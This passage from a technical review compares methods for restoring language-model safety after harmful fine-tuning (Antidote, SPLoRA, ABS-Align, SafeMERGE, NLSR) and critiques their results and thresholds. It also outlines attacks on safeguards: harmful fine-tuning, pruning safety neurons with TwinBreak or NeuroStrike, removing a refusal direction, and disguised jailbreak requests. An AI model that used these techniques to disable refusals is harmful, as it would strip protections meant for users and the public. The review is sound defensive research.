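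1. Collect harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Huang and colleagues used 2,000.
2. Run them through the fine-tuned model and compute every weight's score.
3. Build a mask that holds a 1 for each of the highest-scoring weights and a 0 for the rest. The mask ratio α is the share of ones.
4. Multiply each weight by one minus its mask value, which sets the masked weights to zero.

For example, suppose that a neuron has four weights and α is 25%, so one weight has to go.

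| Weight | Norm of input, harmful text | Score, harmful text | Norm of input, harmless text | Score, harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Antidote deletes the second weight and leaves (0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.4). But the second weight also has the highest score on harmless text, so deleting it will probably make the model's ordinary answers worse. The third input is three times as active on harmful text as on harmless text, but Antidote keeps its weight because the weight is small. The score measures only how much a weight matters for harmful text.

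The formula also applies the mask to the fine-tuned weights rather than to the update. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 in the aligned model to 0.52, Antidote prunes it to 0 instead of returning it to 0.50, a change 26 times as large as the one fine-tuning made. If the formula is taken literally, Antidote can delete knowledge that the model had before fine-tuning.

### How Antidote performed

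Huang and colleagues aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B by training it on 5,000 safe answers to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe. It is different from the harmfulness score, which runs from 1 to 5.

The table gives results before and after pruning for four tasks. The model classifies sentences as positive or negative in SST2, identifies the topics of news items in AG News, and solves school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For AlpacaEval, ChatGPT judges how often the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

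| Task | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 79.4% → 64.6% | 95.18% → 93.35% |
| AG News | 79.6% → 69.5% | 92.7% → 88.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.8% → 65.3% | 21.9% → 16.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 73.8% → 60.5% | 43.27% → 41.83% |

A harmful score of 64.6% is still very high, but the model was not very safe to begin with. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it at a thousandth of the usual learning rate, which hardly changes the weights, its harmful score was 52.8%. If the aligned model started near that score, pruning reversed a little over half of the damage on SST2.

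Pruning with Antidote did not make a model fine-tuned on harmless data safer. After training on SST2 with no harmful examples, the model's harmful score was 52.3% before pruning and 52.9% after, while its accuracy fell from 95.87% to 93.58%. A company that applied Antidote to every customer's model would therefore slightly reduce the accuracy of models trained on harmless data without making them safer.

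Pruning reduces performance much more on some tasks than on others. The drop on AlpacaEval amounts to fewer than two answers, since the test used only 122 prompts. The loss on GSM8K is much more serious. The model trained at the tiny learning rate solved 4.3% of the problems, so fine-tuning had added about 17.6 points. Pruning removed 5.8 of those points, a third of the gain, even though Huang and colleagues specify a smaller mask for GSM8K than for the other tasks. This was also the smallest loss in their tests of training length. After 40 passes through the data, pruning lowered accuracy from 24.6% to 13.9%, which removed about half of the gain.

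On GSM8K, pruning worked better than simply training the model less, which is an alternative for anyone willing to accept a loss of that size. An unpruned model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ had a harmful score of 70.3% and solved 14.0% of the problems. A model trained at 10⁻⁵ and then pruned had a harmful score of 65.6% and solved 17.5%.

Antidote also remained effective when training conditions changed. As the share of harmful data on SST2 rose from 5% to 50%, Antidote's harmful score rose from 61.2% to 64.5%, while the score for Lisa, the closest competitor, rose from 60.9% to 72.1%. On GSM8K at the highest learning rate, Antidote's harmful score was 68.8%, compared with 77.3% for Lisa and 79.8% with no defence. Antidote also worked on other models. With Gemma-7B on SST2, it reduced the harmful score from 80.9% to 59.4% and accuracy from 96.22% to 94.04%. The pruning stage took about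 two and a half minutes.

The text of the 2024 version understates the accuracy loss shown in its tables. For the learning-rate test, it reports an average loss of 0.38 points, but the averages in the table are 17.32% and 13.86%, a loss of 3.46 points. Huang and colleagues last revised the paper in September 2025, after the machine-learning conference ICML had accepted it, and still say in the abstract that pruning maintains accuracy on downstream tasks. The 2024 tables support this fairly well for SST2 and AlpacaEval, but not for GSM8K.

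### Is the mask specific to harm?

Antidote's rationale assumes that its mask finds the weights responsible for harmful answers in particular. Huang and colleagues tested this by computing the mask's scores on other data. When they used the task's own training examples with all the harmful ones removed, the average harmful score after pruning was 68.48%, only 1.13 points above the 67.35% they got with harmful data. The unpruned models in the main SST2 test averaged about 78.8% at the same shares of harmful data, so harmless data gave about 90% of the reduction in harmful score that harmful data did.

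Harmful data did better at all four shares, so it may have a small real effect, but each score is based on 1,000 requests and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Judging by these figures, the mask seems to find mostly weights important for nearly any text, although Huang and colleagues conclude that harmful data is necessary.

Another of their tests supports this. Without data, the Wanda score is just the size of the weight, and pruning the largest weights gave a harmful score of 72.1%. Using 1,000 harmful examples to calculate the Wanda score lowered the harmful score to 69.3%. If the unpruned model was the one from the main SST2 test, which had a harmful score of 79.4%, then weight size alone accounts for about 70% of the improvement.

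Pruning deletes generally important weights, yet it reduces harm more than it reduces task accuracy. One explanation is that harmful fine-tuning leaves the model in a fragile state that almost any disturbance can upset. In support of this, *Panacea* found that adding random changes to a fine-tuned model's weights also stops harmful behaviour, though it lowers task performance. The simplest alternative is that pruning makes the model incoherent, since a moderation model won't flag nonsense as harmful. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because an incoherent model could hardly have kept its AlpacaEval score.

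Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that pruning restores part of the alignment. They measured how far the model's internal states on safety data had moved from those of the aligned model, and found that pruning reduced the distance. Pruning that merely damaged the model would more likely have increased it. However, this test doesn't show that the harmful examples were needed to find the right weights.

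Huang and colleagues compare the data sources only by harmful score. The most useful missing result is task accuracy under each mask. If the mask from harmless task data reduced accuracy much more than the mask from harmful data, the harmful data would be worth collecting after all, because it would help the pruning avoid weights the task needs. A random mask of the same size would be another good check.

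A more specific mask may be possible. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues from pruning experiments that harmful answers depend on a separate mechanism shared across types of harm. If this is right, the weakness lies in how Antidote scores weights, because it never compares harmful text with harmless text.

### Comparing unsafe answers with safe ones

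Si, Li and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, but they aim to remove unsafe behaviour that an aligned model has kept from pre-training, whether or not it has been fine-tuned for a task. They propose that aligned models contain "unsafe tickets", small networks that produce harmful answers. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large neural network contains much smaller networks that can perform well by themselves.

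They first put a range of prompts to the model and use a safety classifier to sort its answers into safe and unsafe ones. This matters because a prompt that a public dataset labels as dangerous may not produce an unsafe answer from the model in question, in which case it reveals nothing about the weights to remove. They group similar answers together and pick 32 varied examples of each kind. Then they compute a Wanda score for each weight on each set, counting only the activity during the answer and leaving out the prompt. The final score is

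I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

In the four-weight example, the ratios are 1, 1.14, 3 and 1. The method would delete the third weight, whose input is much more active on harmful text, and keep the second, which Antidote deletes. Both scores contain the factor |w|, so apart from the effect of ε, the size of the weight cancels out and every weight that receives the same input gets the same ratio. Within one matrix, the method in effect chooses which inputs to cut off rather than which individual weights to delete.

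Si and colleagues remove the weights gradually. At each step they prune 10% of one part of the model, such as one weight matrix, then recompute the scores, and they stop once they have removed at least 3% of all the weights. The simpler of their two procedures always prunes the part with the highest score. The other, a beam search, keeps several partly pruned models and continues with those that have become worse at unsafe text while remaining good at safe text. (Their printed formula for this choice has its sign reversed, and would favour the opposite.)

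The table shows the results of the beam search on three models from the French company Mistral.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

The drop in unsafe answers is large, and much larger than Antidote's. But Si and colleagues understate the loss of utility when they call it minimal. Each model lost about a point on MT-Bench, and the smallest refused nearly half of the harmless requests, twice as many as before. The requests come from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use. Safety probably improved partly because the models became more likely to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

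The pruning had to be gradual. When Si and colleagues pruned 3% of Mistral-7B evenly in a single pass, its MT-Bench score fell from 8.07 to 2.70, and 11.2% of its answers were still unsafe. Deleting the most important 10% of a whole model's weights in one pass should therefore ruin it. Yet Antidote's main SST2 result matches a mask ratio of 10% in Huang and colleagues' own comparison of ratios, and the model still worked. The mask may have covered only the small matrices of the LoRA adapters. This is a guess, since the paper describes scoring every parameter in the model, but it would also explain why pruning brought the internal states closer to those of the aligned model.

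Pruning an aligned model in advance may not protect it against later fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored harmful answers in models that had lost the ability to produce them through pruning. Some of the effect of pruning remained. When the researchers also prefilled the start of each answer, a judge model gave the unpruned models a median score of 9 for how useful their answers would be to a malicious user. The pruned models produced more answers with scores of 1 to 4, which were coherent but of no practical use.

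### Deleting a layer's whole update

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (SPLoRA; Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) addresses damage from fine-tuning by editing only the adapter. It removes the entire update from selected layers, which returns those layers exactly to the aligned model's weights. The method needs no data or training, but it does need the base model, because it uses the alignment difference V and Safe LoRA's exact projector P.

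For each layer, Ao and colleagues compute the distance between the update and its projection,

d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖,

which is the size of the part that projection would remove. They regard a large distance as a sign that the layer has departed from the aligned model's safe directions. They then convert d into a score called E-DIEM, for Empirical Dimension Insensitive Euclidean Metric:

E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min) / IQR × (d − mean of d).

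Subtracting the mean makes the score positive for layers with above-average distance and negative for the rest. Dividing by the interquartile range (IQR), the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the distances, expresses each deviation relative to the typical spread. Ao and colleagues prefer the IQR to the variance in the original DIEM formula because a few extreme layers hardly affect the IQR. The factor s_max − s_min, the gap between the largest and smallest distances, sets the overall scale.

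Suppose five layers have distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The mean is 4, the interquartile range is 4 − 2 = 2, and s_max − s_min is 9, so each layer's score is its deviation from the mean multiplied by 9 / 2 = 4.5. The scores are −13.5, −9, −4.5, 0 and 27. Ao and colleagues prune a layer's update if its score reaches the threshold, which they set so that the ten highest-scoring layers are pruned.

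The scores are in the same order as the distances. If the mean, the IQR and the scale are the same for every layer, as the formulas indicate, E-DIEM's normalisation can't change the ranking, so choosing the ten layers with the highest scores is the same as choosing the ten with the largest d.

The original DIEM also subtracts a constant from d and multiplies by another, so it should choose the same ten layers as E-DIEM when the layers are the same size. The matrices that Ao and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B-Chat are all the same size. Yet they report a ROUGE-1 score of 30.86 and an attack success rate of 6.92% with E-DIEM, compared with 30.32 and 7.03% with DIEM. These differences may come from variation unrelated to the choice of layers, although Ao and colleagues take them as evidence for E-DIEM.

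Unlike cosine similarity, d grows with the size of an update, so SPLoRA tends to delete the layers that changed most, whether or not the changes were harmful. This may be why Ao and colleagues found that E-DIEM picked layers throughout the network, while cosine similarity picked mostly the first and last ones. SPLoRA also has the same flaw as the exact projector, since every distance is zero if V is invertible.

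### How SPLoRA performed

Ao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, the same recipe that Hsu and colleagues used for Safe LoRA. The table gives scores before fine-tuning, after LoRA fine-tuning, and after SPLoRA, in that order.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.85 → 31.04 → 30.86 | 5.22% → 25.32% → 6.92% |
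| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.65 → 30.94 → 31.12 | 6.15% → 22.52% → 5.73% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.38 → 35.35 → 37.82 | 6.62% → 23.52% → 8.85% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 23.58 → 32.61 → 34.32 | 9.26% → 70.46% → 25.64% |

On the three Llama models, deletion brought the attack success rate back almost to its original level. Gemma remained much less safe than before fine-tuning, as it did with Safe LoRA. Llama-2 lost only 2% of its ROUGE-1 gain from fine-tuning, and the other three models summarised better after the updates to ten layers were deleted. Llama-3-8B improved by 2.47 points, more than a quarter of what fine-tuning had added.

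Ao and colleagues suggest that their choice of layers helps performance, because heavy changes to the first and last layers can harm it and E-DIEM avoids concentrating its edits there. This could explain why SPLoRA beat Safe LoRA on all four models, but it doesn't explain why deleting updates would work better than keeping them.

Overfitting is a more likely reason for the improvement. The models saw about 1,100 examples five times each, and an adapter that has begun to memorise its examples may do better on new ones if it loses some of what it learned. The harmful examples were also unrelated to summarising, so removing their influence could help. On Gemma, every defence that Ao and colleagues tested scored higher than plain LoRA, and on Llama-3-8B all but one did, including methods that delete nothing. Plain LoRA was evidently a weak baseline on those two models, so pruning alone can't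 explain the improvement. For Llama-3.2-1B, the gain of 0.18 points is too small to be meaningful.

Ao and colleagues also tested a version of the method that projects the selected updates instead of deleting them. The Safe LoRA experiments lacked a similar comparison. On Llama-2, projection gave a ROUGE-1 of 31.12 and an attack success rate of 6.73%, almost the same as deletion. Across the four models, deletion had the higher ROUGE-1 on three, and projection had the lower harmfulness score on three, usually by small margins. The parts of the updates that projection kept made little difference to summaries or refusals, which fits the suspicion that projecting an update often amounts to deleting it.

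SPLoRA also worked when the fine-tuning data had no deliberately harmful examples. After Llama-2 had trained on Alpaca alone, it cut the attack success rate from 25.23% to 4.61% and raised ROUGE-1 from 24.57 to 25.03. With 100 harmful examples mixed into 1,000 from Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 80.81% to 7.18%, and ROUGE-1 rose from 24.32 to 25.32.

Some of the measurements are hard to trust. For the model trained on Alpaca alone, Ao and colleagues list an average harmfulness score of 0.79 after pruning, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The attack success rate of the original Llama-2 is 5.22% in their dialogue experiment and 15.45% in the mixed Alpaca experiment, although it was the same model without fine-tuning in both. Their phrase search for refusals has the same weaknesses as Hsu and colleagues'. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues later got weaker results with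 the method.

Ao and colleagues present faster answers as another benefit of pruning. After pruning, Llama-2 summarised 1,500 dialogues in 994 seconds, down from 1,131. A user who merges the adapter into the model's weights before use is unlikely to see this saving.

### Pruning during safety training

Antidote, SPLoRA and the removal of unsafe tickets all try to delete something harmful. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) introduces ABS-Align, which instead prunes the parts of the model that make it safe and later restores them. The method addresses a weakness in open-weight models. Earlier studies found that refusals depend heavily on a few thousand neurons, so an attacker with the weights can find those neurons, set them to zero and get a model that answers harmful requests but is otherwise about as capable as before.

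ABS-Align uses such an attack, TwinBreak, to locate the safety neurons. TwinBreak compares the model's activity on pairs of nearly identical prompts, only one of which is malicious. It selects the 1% of neurons in each examined layer whose activity differs most, prunes them, and repeats this for five rounds. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then train the model on pairs of good and bad answers using direct preference optimisation, a standard method that makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. During training, they switch off more and more of the safety neurons, starting with the most important, so the model can keep refusing only if it learns to do so with other neurons. After training, they restore all the safety neurons, which gives the model both the old refusal mechanism and the new one.

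The neurons are removed gradually because deleting them all at once would leave the model with little safety to build on and would weaken its other abilities. If removal started with the least important neurons, the model would go on refusing as before and training would have little to correct.

The table shows how well four attacks worked before and after this training. The first three columns give scores from 0 to 1 for how useful the answers are to an attacker. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike prune safety neurons, and the third attack removes a single internal direction that carries refusal. The last column gives the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, averaged over ten ways of disguising them, such as role play or an appeal to authority.

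| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

TwinBreak ran a new search for safety neurons in the trained model, so its poor results suggest that refusals no longer depended on a small group of neurons that it could find. Results for Circuit Breaker, another form of safety training, support this. On Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breaker limited the success rate of disguised requests to 16.1%, slightly better than ABS-Align, but NeuroStrike still scored 0.79 against it.

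The side effects were small. Needless refusals rose from 2% to 4% on Gemma and stayed level or fell on the other models, although the training data included 150 prompts from the same benchmark. On HellaSwag, Gemma's score fell from 60.25% to 57.99% and Llama-3-8B's rose from 64.92% to 67.27%.

Spreading safety across more of the network might also protect it during fine-tuning, because an update would have to change more of the model to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the attacks they try to resist, so it is unknown whether their models would withstand even the ten harmful examples that were enough to break Llama-2-7b-Chat's safety in 2023.

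## How do thresholds choose what to change, and how much tuning do they take?

Projection and pruning edit part of an update, and most methods need a rule to choose that part. The rule scores each layer, neuron or weight and compares the score with a cut-off. Safe LoRA uses such a rule to choose which layers to project, SPLoRA to choose which layers' updates to delete, and Antidote to choose which weights to set to zero. Someone has to set the cut-off, and much of the complaint about extra tuning is about how hard that is.

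### Cut-offs and rankings

In Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues compute a cosine score between each layer's update and its projected version. The user can set a threshold τ and project every layer that scores below it, or pick a number K and project the K layers with the lowest scores.

A fixed τ can leave a harmless update alone, since every layer may score above the cut-off. Ranking the layers and editing the bottom K always changes K layers, even if nothing is wrong. But a ranking still works when all the scores shift together, as they may on a different model, while a fixed τ could then select every layer or none. Antidote's mask ratio behaves like a ranking because it always removes the same share of the weights, which is why Antidote lowered the accuracy of a model whose training data contained nothing harmful.

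### How much a cosine threshold removes

If the edit is a true orthogonal projection, the threshold also fixes the minimum that each edited layer loses. Hsu and colleagues do not draw this out, but it takes only two lines. Let P be the projector. The inner product of two matrices multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. Since the part that P discards is perpendicular to the part it keeps, the inner product of ΔW and PΔW is simply ‖PΔW‖², the energy of the kept part. Dividing by the two norms gives the cosine:

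cos = ‖PΔW‖² / (‖ΔW‖ × ‖PΔW‖) = ‖PΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖

cos² = ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

The squared cosine is therefore the share of the update's energy that remains after projection. A layer projected at τ = 0.35 has a cosine below 0.35, so its update keeps less than 0.35² = 12.25% of its energy.

In the earlier example, the update is (3, 4) and the safe subspace is the horizontal line. The update's projection is (3, 0), and the cosine between them is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. At τ = 0.5, the update passes the test and keeps all its energy. At τ = 0.65, the same update fails and loses 64% of its energy.

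At τ = 0.5, every layer keeps either 100% of its energy or less than 25%. Raising the threshold changes more layers, but the added layers lose less energy than those already being changed. At τ = 0.7, for example, a layer just under the cut-off loses 51%.

These figures do not apply exactly to C, the faster operator that Safe LoRA uses by default, because C scales the parts of an update by different amounts. In the earlier two-by-two example, C kept about 7% of the energy at a cosine of 0.96, while a true projector would have kept about 93% at the same cosine.

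With C, the cosine measures how evenly the operator shrinks the update, and it is low only when the multipliers differ greatly across the parts of the update. An update with no particular relation to V spreads its energy about evenly over V's directions, so its cosine depends only on V's singular values. Layers in which alignment training was concentrated in a few directions would then have a low cosine whatever the fine-tuning data contained. A low cosine under C is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned something harmful, and there is no reason to expect the same τ to suit two models.

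### SafeMERGE: merging the layers that fail the test

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's cosine test, including the operator C, but do something milder to the layers that fail it. They train a second adapter on safety examples, such as harmful requests with safe replies. Where a layer's cosine is below τ, they replace its update with a weighted average,

αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe,

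and they leave the other layers alone. With α = 0.8, a failing layer gets 80% of what it learned for the task plus 20% of the safety adapter's update.

In this report's terms, SafeMERGE combines a hard threshold with a soft edit. The task update in a merged layer keeps α² of its energy (64% at α = 0.8), however low the layer scored. SafeMERGE uses C only to choose layers, so C doesn't unpredictably shrink the updates in the finished model.

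Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on ordinary task data with no harmful examples added. The table shows their results for the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers to DirectHarm (a public set of harmful requests) that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7% / 5.0% | 27.4% / 27.8% | 26.2% / 10.2% | 27.0% / 7.5% |
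| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8% / 11.3% | 78.2% / 28.3% | 77.9% / 15.1% | 78.5% / 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4% / 18.2% | 70.1% / 25.3% | 74.4% / 22.3% | 72.9% / 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6% / 14.2% | 77.0% / 22.1% | 78.1% / 19.4% | 78.4% / 10.1% |

SafeMERGE lost about 9% of the task gain on Llama-2 and none on the other models, three of which ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning. Safe LoRA lost about 26% of the gain on Llama-2 and 8% on Llama-3.1. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, SafeMERGE lost 2% of the gain on Llama-2 and none on the other models.

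The comparison with Safe LoRA isn't quite fair, because SafeMERGE uses safety examples and Safe LoRA doesn't. SafeInstruct is a fairer comparison, because it mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. With 2,500 examples, it matched SafeMERGE on Llama-2, where 7.5% of answers were unsafe, but on the other three models 12.5% to 13.7% of its answers were unsafe. Its accuracy was also up to about a point lower than SafeMERGE's across all four models. So merging seems to help beyond the effect of the extra data.

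Djuhera and colleagues also say that general abilities survived. This means little for Llama-2, because the original model already did no better than guessing on MMLU, scoring 23.6% on questions with four options.

They also tested the choice of score. When they selected layers by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.1% on Llama-3.1, with 17.4% of answers unsafe, and to 45.3% on Qwen-2. Both accuracies are far below those of the original models. A different choice of layers seems unlikely to cause that, because the edit is only a mild average of two working adapters, so something else may have differed between the runs. If the result did hold generally, it would count against SPLoRA, which ranks layers by distance and reports better results than Safe LoRA's cosine rule.

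### NLSR: replacing the neurons that matter for safety

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, object that editing a whole layer also overwrites neurons the task needs. Their method, neuron-level safety realignment, edits only part of a layer and puts healthy values in place of damaged ones:

1. Build a reference model that is safer than the aligned one. Yi and colleagues take the adapter weights W₀ from a model trained on safe answers and the weights Wₐ from the same model after preference training, then continue in the same direction: (1 + β)Wₐ − βW₀. With β = 0.9, a weight that rose from 0.10 to 0.20 goes on to 0.29.
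2. Use safety data to find the 20% of the reference adapter's entries that matter most for its answers. The paper refers to them as safety-critical neurons, although they are single entries of A and B.
3. For each layer, compute the cosine similarity between these entries in the fine-tuned model and in the reference model.
4. Rank the layers by similarity and draw at random which ones to repair, with better odds for the least similar. In those layers, copy the safety-critical entries from the reference model.

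NLSR tests whole layers for damage and then uses a random draw to select which ones to repair. It replaces all the safety-critical entries in a selected layer, including any that fine-tuning left intact. By the default formula, even the most damaged layer has only about a 50% chance of being repaired, and less damaged layers have a lower chance.

Yi and colleagues aligned the base version of Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the share of unsafe answers.

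| Task | No defence | Safe LoRA, τ = 0.6 | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94.8% / 56.6% | 94.0% / 52.1% | 95.2% / 20.4% |
| AG News | 88.8% / 55.7% | 75.7% / 48.5% | 87.8% / 19.7% |
| GSM8K | 51.0% / 53.2% | 27.2% / 45.0% | 55.6% / 15.4% |

NLSR made the model much safer and lowered accuracy by at most one point. Much of the improvement comes from the exaggerated reference model. In a separate test on AG News, copying from the reference model left 29.9% of answers unsafe, compared with 44.4% when copying from the ordinary aligned model. NLSR also depends on the preference training. When the model had learned only from safe answers, the repair only reduced unsafe answers on SST2 from 53.3% to 46.6%.

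That 29.9% is hard to reconcile with the 19.7% in the table, because Yi and colleagues list the same sparsity and layer settings for both. GSM8K has a similar gap, with figures of 25.1% and 15.4%. The random draw of layers might explain gaps of this size. If so, a user could run NLSR twice with identical settings and get noticeably different models.

The Safe LoRA column is more relevant to tuning. On the same model, Safe LoRA lost less than a point on SST2, 13 points on AG News and nearly 24 on GSM8K. Yi and colleagues fixed τ at 0.6 for all tasks, whereas a careful user would adjust it for each one. Their V may also have been unusual. They aligned the model with rank-128 adapters, so if they computed V from that model and its base, V covered only a small fraction of the 4,096 output directions, and projecting onto it would delete far more than usual. Still, someone who applied a published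 threshold to a new model could easily get a similar result.

### What happens when researchers vary the setting

Hsu and colleagues found the best balance between safety and task performance when they projected about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and about 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attribute the difference to weaker alignment in Llama-3. That may be right, but two models are too few to establish it, and the learning rate, batch size and number of passes also differed.

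In the Llama-2 sweep, projecting more layers tended to make the summaries worse. The paper reports that with 11% of layers projected, ROUGE-1 fell by less than 2% and the harmfulness score fell by more than 2. The second figure must be an error, because the score was 2.63 before the edit and cannot go below 1, so it could have fallen by at most 1.63.

The right number of layers also seems to depend on the data. Hsu and colleagues projected 7 layers when 10% of the examples were harmful, 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. It is unclear from the paper whether a constant cut-off of 0.35 produced these counts or the researchers set them by hand. If the cut-off produced them, the rule adapted to the data by itself, which would be a real strength. Setting them by hand would require knowing how much of the data was harmful, and a company that fine-tunes models for customers wouldn't know that.

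Other groups have chosen different thresholds for the same test. Djuhera and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 1.0 for Safe LoRA, and their best values for SafeMERGE were 0.65 to 0.75. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried 0.35 on their own models, but it selected so few blocks that almost nothing changed, so they kept the released code's default of 0.5.

This would be expected if the score depends heavily on V. Djuhera and colleagues saw a direct sign of this on Qwen-2. When they built V with a safety-tuned model instead of the base model, Safe LoRA projected mostly the same layers but needed a different threshold to select them. The order of the layers was more stable than their scores, which favours choosing layers by rank over using a fixed cut-off.

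Yi and colleagues reach a similar view from the similarity scores in NLSR. They compared models aligned with two preference-training methods, ORPO and KTO. At a cut-off of 0.2, the ORPO model had fewer than a fifth as many "broken" layers as the KTO model. They conclude that no uniform threshold can serve both, which is why they use a ranked draw.

Ao and colleagues gave up fixed thresholds for SPLoRA after a sweep on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on dialogue summaries with some harmful examples:

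| Layers pruned | Threshold | ROUGE-1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 29.76 | 7.93% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 30.86 | 6.92% |
| 15 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 7.56% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 28.48 | 8.62% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.88 quadrupled the number of pruned layers, so a user would have to tune the threshold to the second decimal place. Ao and colleagues fixed the number of layers at ten instead.

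The evidence for pruning ten layers is weaker than the table makes it look. Deleting a layer's update returns that layer to the aligned model, whose attack success rate was 5.22%, so deleting more updates should bring the rate closer to that figure. Instead, the rate rose when more than ten layers were pruned. Pruning five layers also hurt the summaries more than pruning ten. Both results are hard to explain as effects of pruning, and the differences are small, so ten layers may have scored best by chance. The exact number seems to matter little for safety, since every pruned model's attack success rate was far below the unpruned model's 25.32%.

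For Antidote the setting matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues varied the mask ratio on SST2:

| Mask ratio | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 79.4% | 95.18% |
| 0.01 | 73.6% | 94.95% |
| 0.05 | 68.7% | 94.50% |
| 0.10 | 64.6% | 93.35% |
| 0.15 | 58.9% | 91.06% |
| 0.25 | 57.0% | 80.05% |

Increasing pruning from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered the harmful score by 5.7 points and accuracy by 2.3 points. Increasing it from 0.15 to 0.25 lowered the harmful score by only another 1.9 points, but accuracy fell by 11 points. Somewhere past 0.15, pruning starts to do serious harm to task performance while adding little safety. The method has no way to detect this, so a user who guessed 0.25 would lose much of the model's accuracy without warning.

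The safe range also differs between tasks. Huang and colleagues used a ratio of 0.05 for GSM8K and state a default of 0.2 for the other tasks, although their main SST2 result matches the row for 0.10. In their comparison across tasks, they write that they did not tune the ratio for each dataset, which seems inconsistent with using a different ratio for GSM8K.

### Training-free and tuning-free

Several of these papers describe their methods as training-free, which means only that the edit itself involves no further training. A method is tuning-free if nobody has to choose its settings by looking at results, which is a much stronger property. The table lists the requirements of each method that edits a finished update.

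| Method | Settings | Data for the edit | Other models | Trial runs in the papers | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | τ or K | None | Base model, or a deliberately damaged one | Various layer counts; τ from 0.1 to 1.0 in a later paper | About 0.009 seconds to compute C |
| SPLoRA | Number of layers | None | Base model | Four layer counts | One exact projection per layer |
| Antidote | Mask ratio | 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers | None | Six mask ratios | About two and a half minutes |
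| SafeMERGE | τ, α, amount of safety data | 100 to 2,500 safety examples | Base model, safety adapter | τ and α together; four safety adapters per model | Training the safety adapter; merging runs on an ordinary processor |
| NLSR | β, share of neurons, share of layers | 2,000 safe answers and 2,000 preference pairs | Two stages of the aligned model | Each setting varied | About 200 seconds, plus training for the reference model |
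| CSULoRA | Two fixed constants | None | Base model | None required | Matrix decompositions |

Hsu and colleagues call Safe LoRA training-free and data-free, which is accurate for a user who already knows τ. Finding τ takes data, because someone has to try several values and test each edited model on harmful requests and on the task.

NLSR's claim to be training-free is harder to justify. The repair needs no training, but the reference model comes from two rounds of training on 4,000 examples in total. A developer who aligned the model may have the versions from both stages, but someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has only the final one.

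SafeMERGE likewise needs no retraining of the task model, but it needs a safety adapter. Djuhera and colleagues trained four safety adapters for each model, using 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and kept the safest. More data did not always help. On Qwen-2, 6.8% of answers were unsafe with 500 examples and 9.2% with 2,500. The amount of safety data therefore also needs tuning, but the adapter doesn't depend on the task, so a company could train it once and reuse it for every customer.

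Djuhera and colleagues also warn against choosing the threshold τ separately from the weight α, because a smaller α makes each merge stronger and changes how many layers should be merged. Searching over ten thresholds and four weights would mean testing 40 models.

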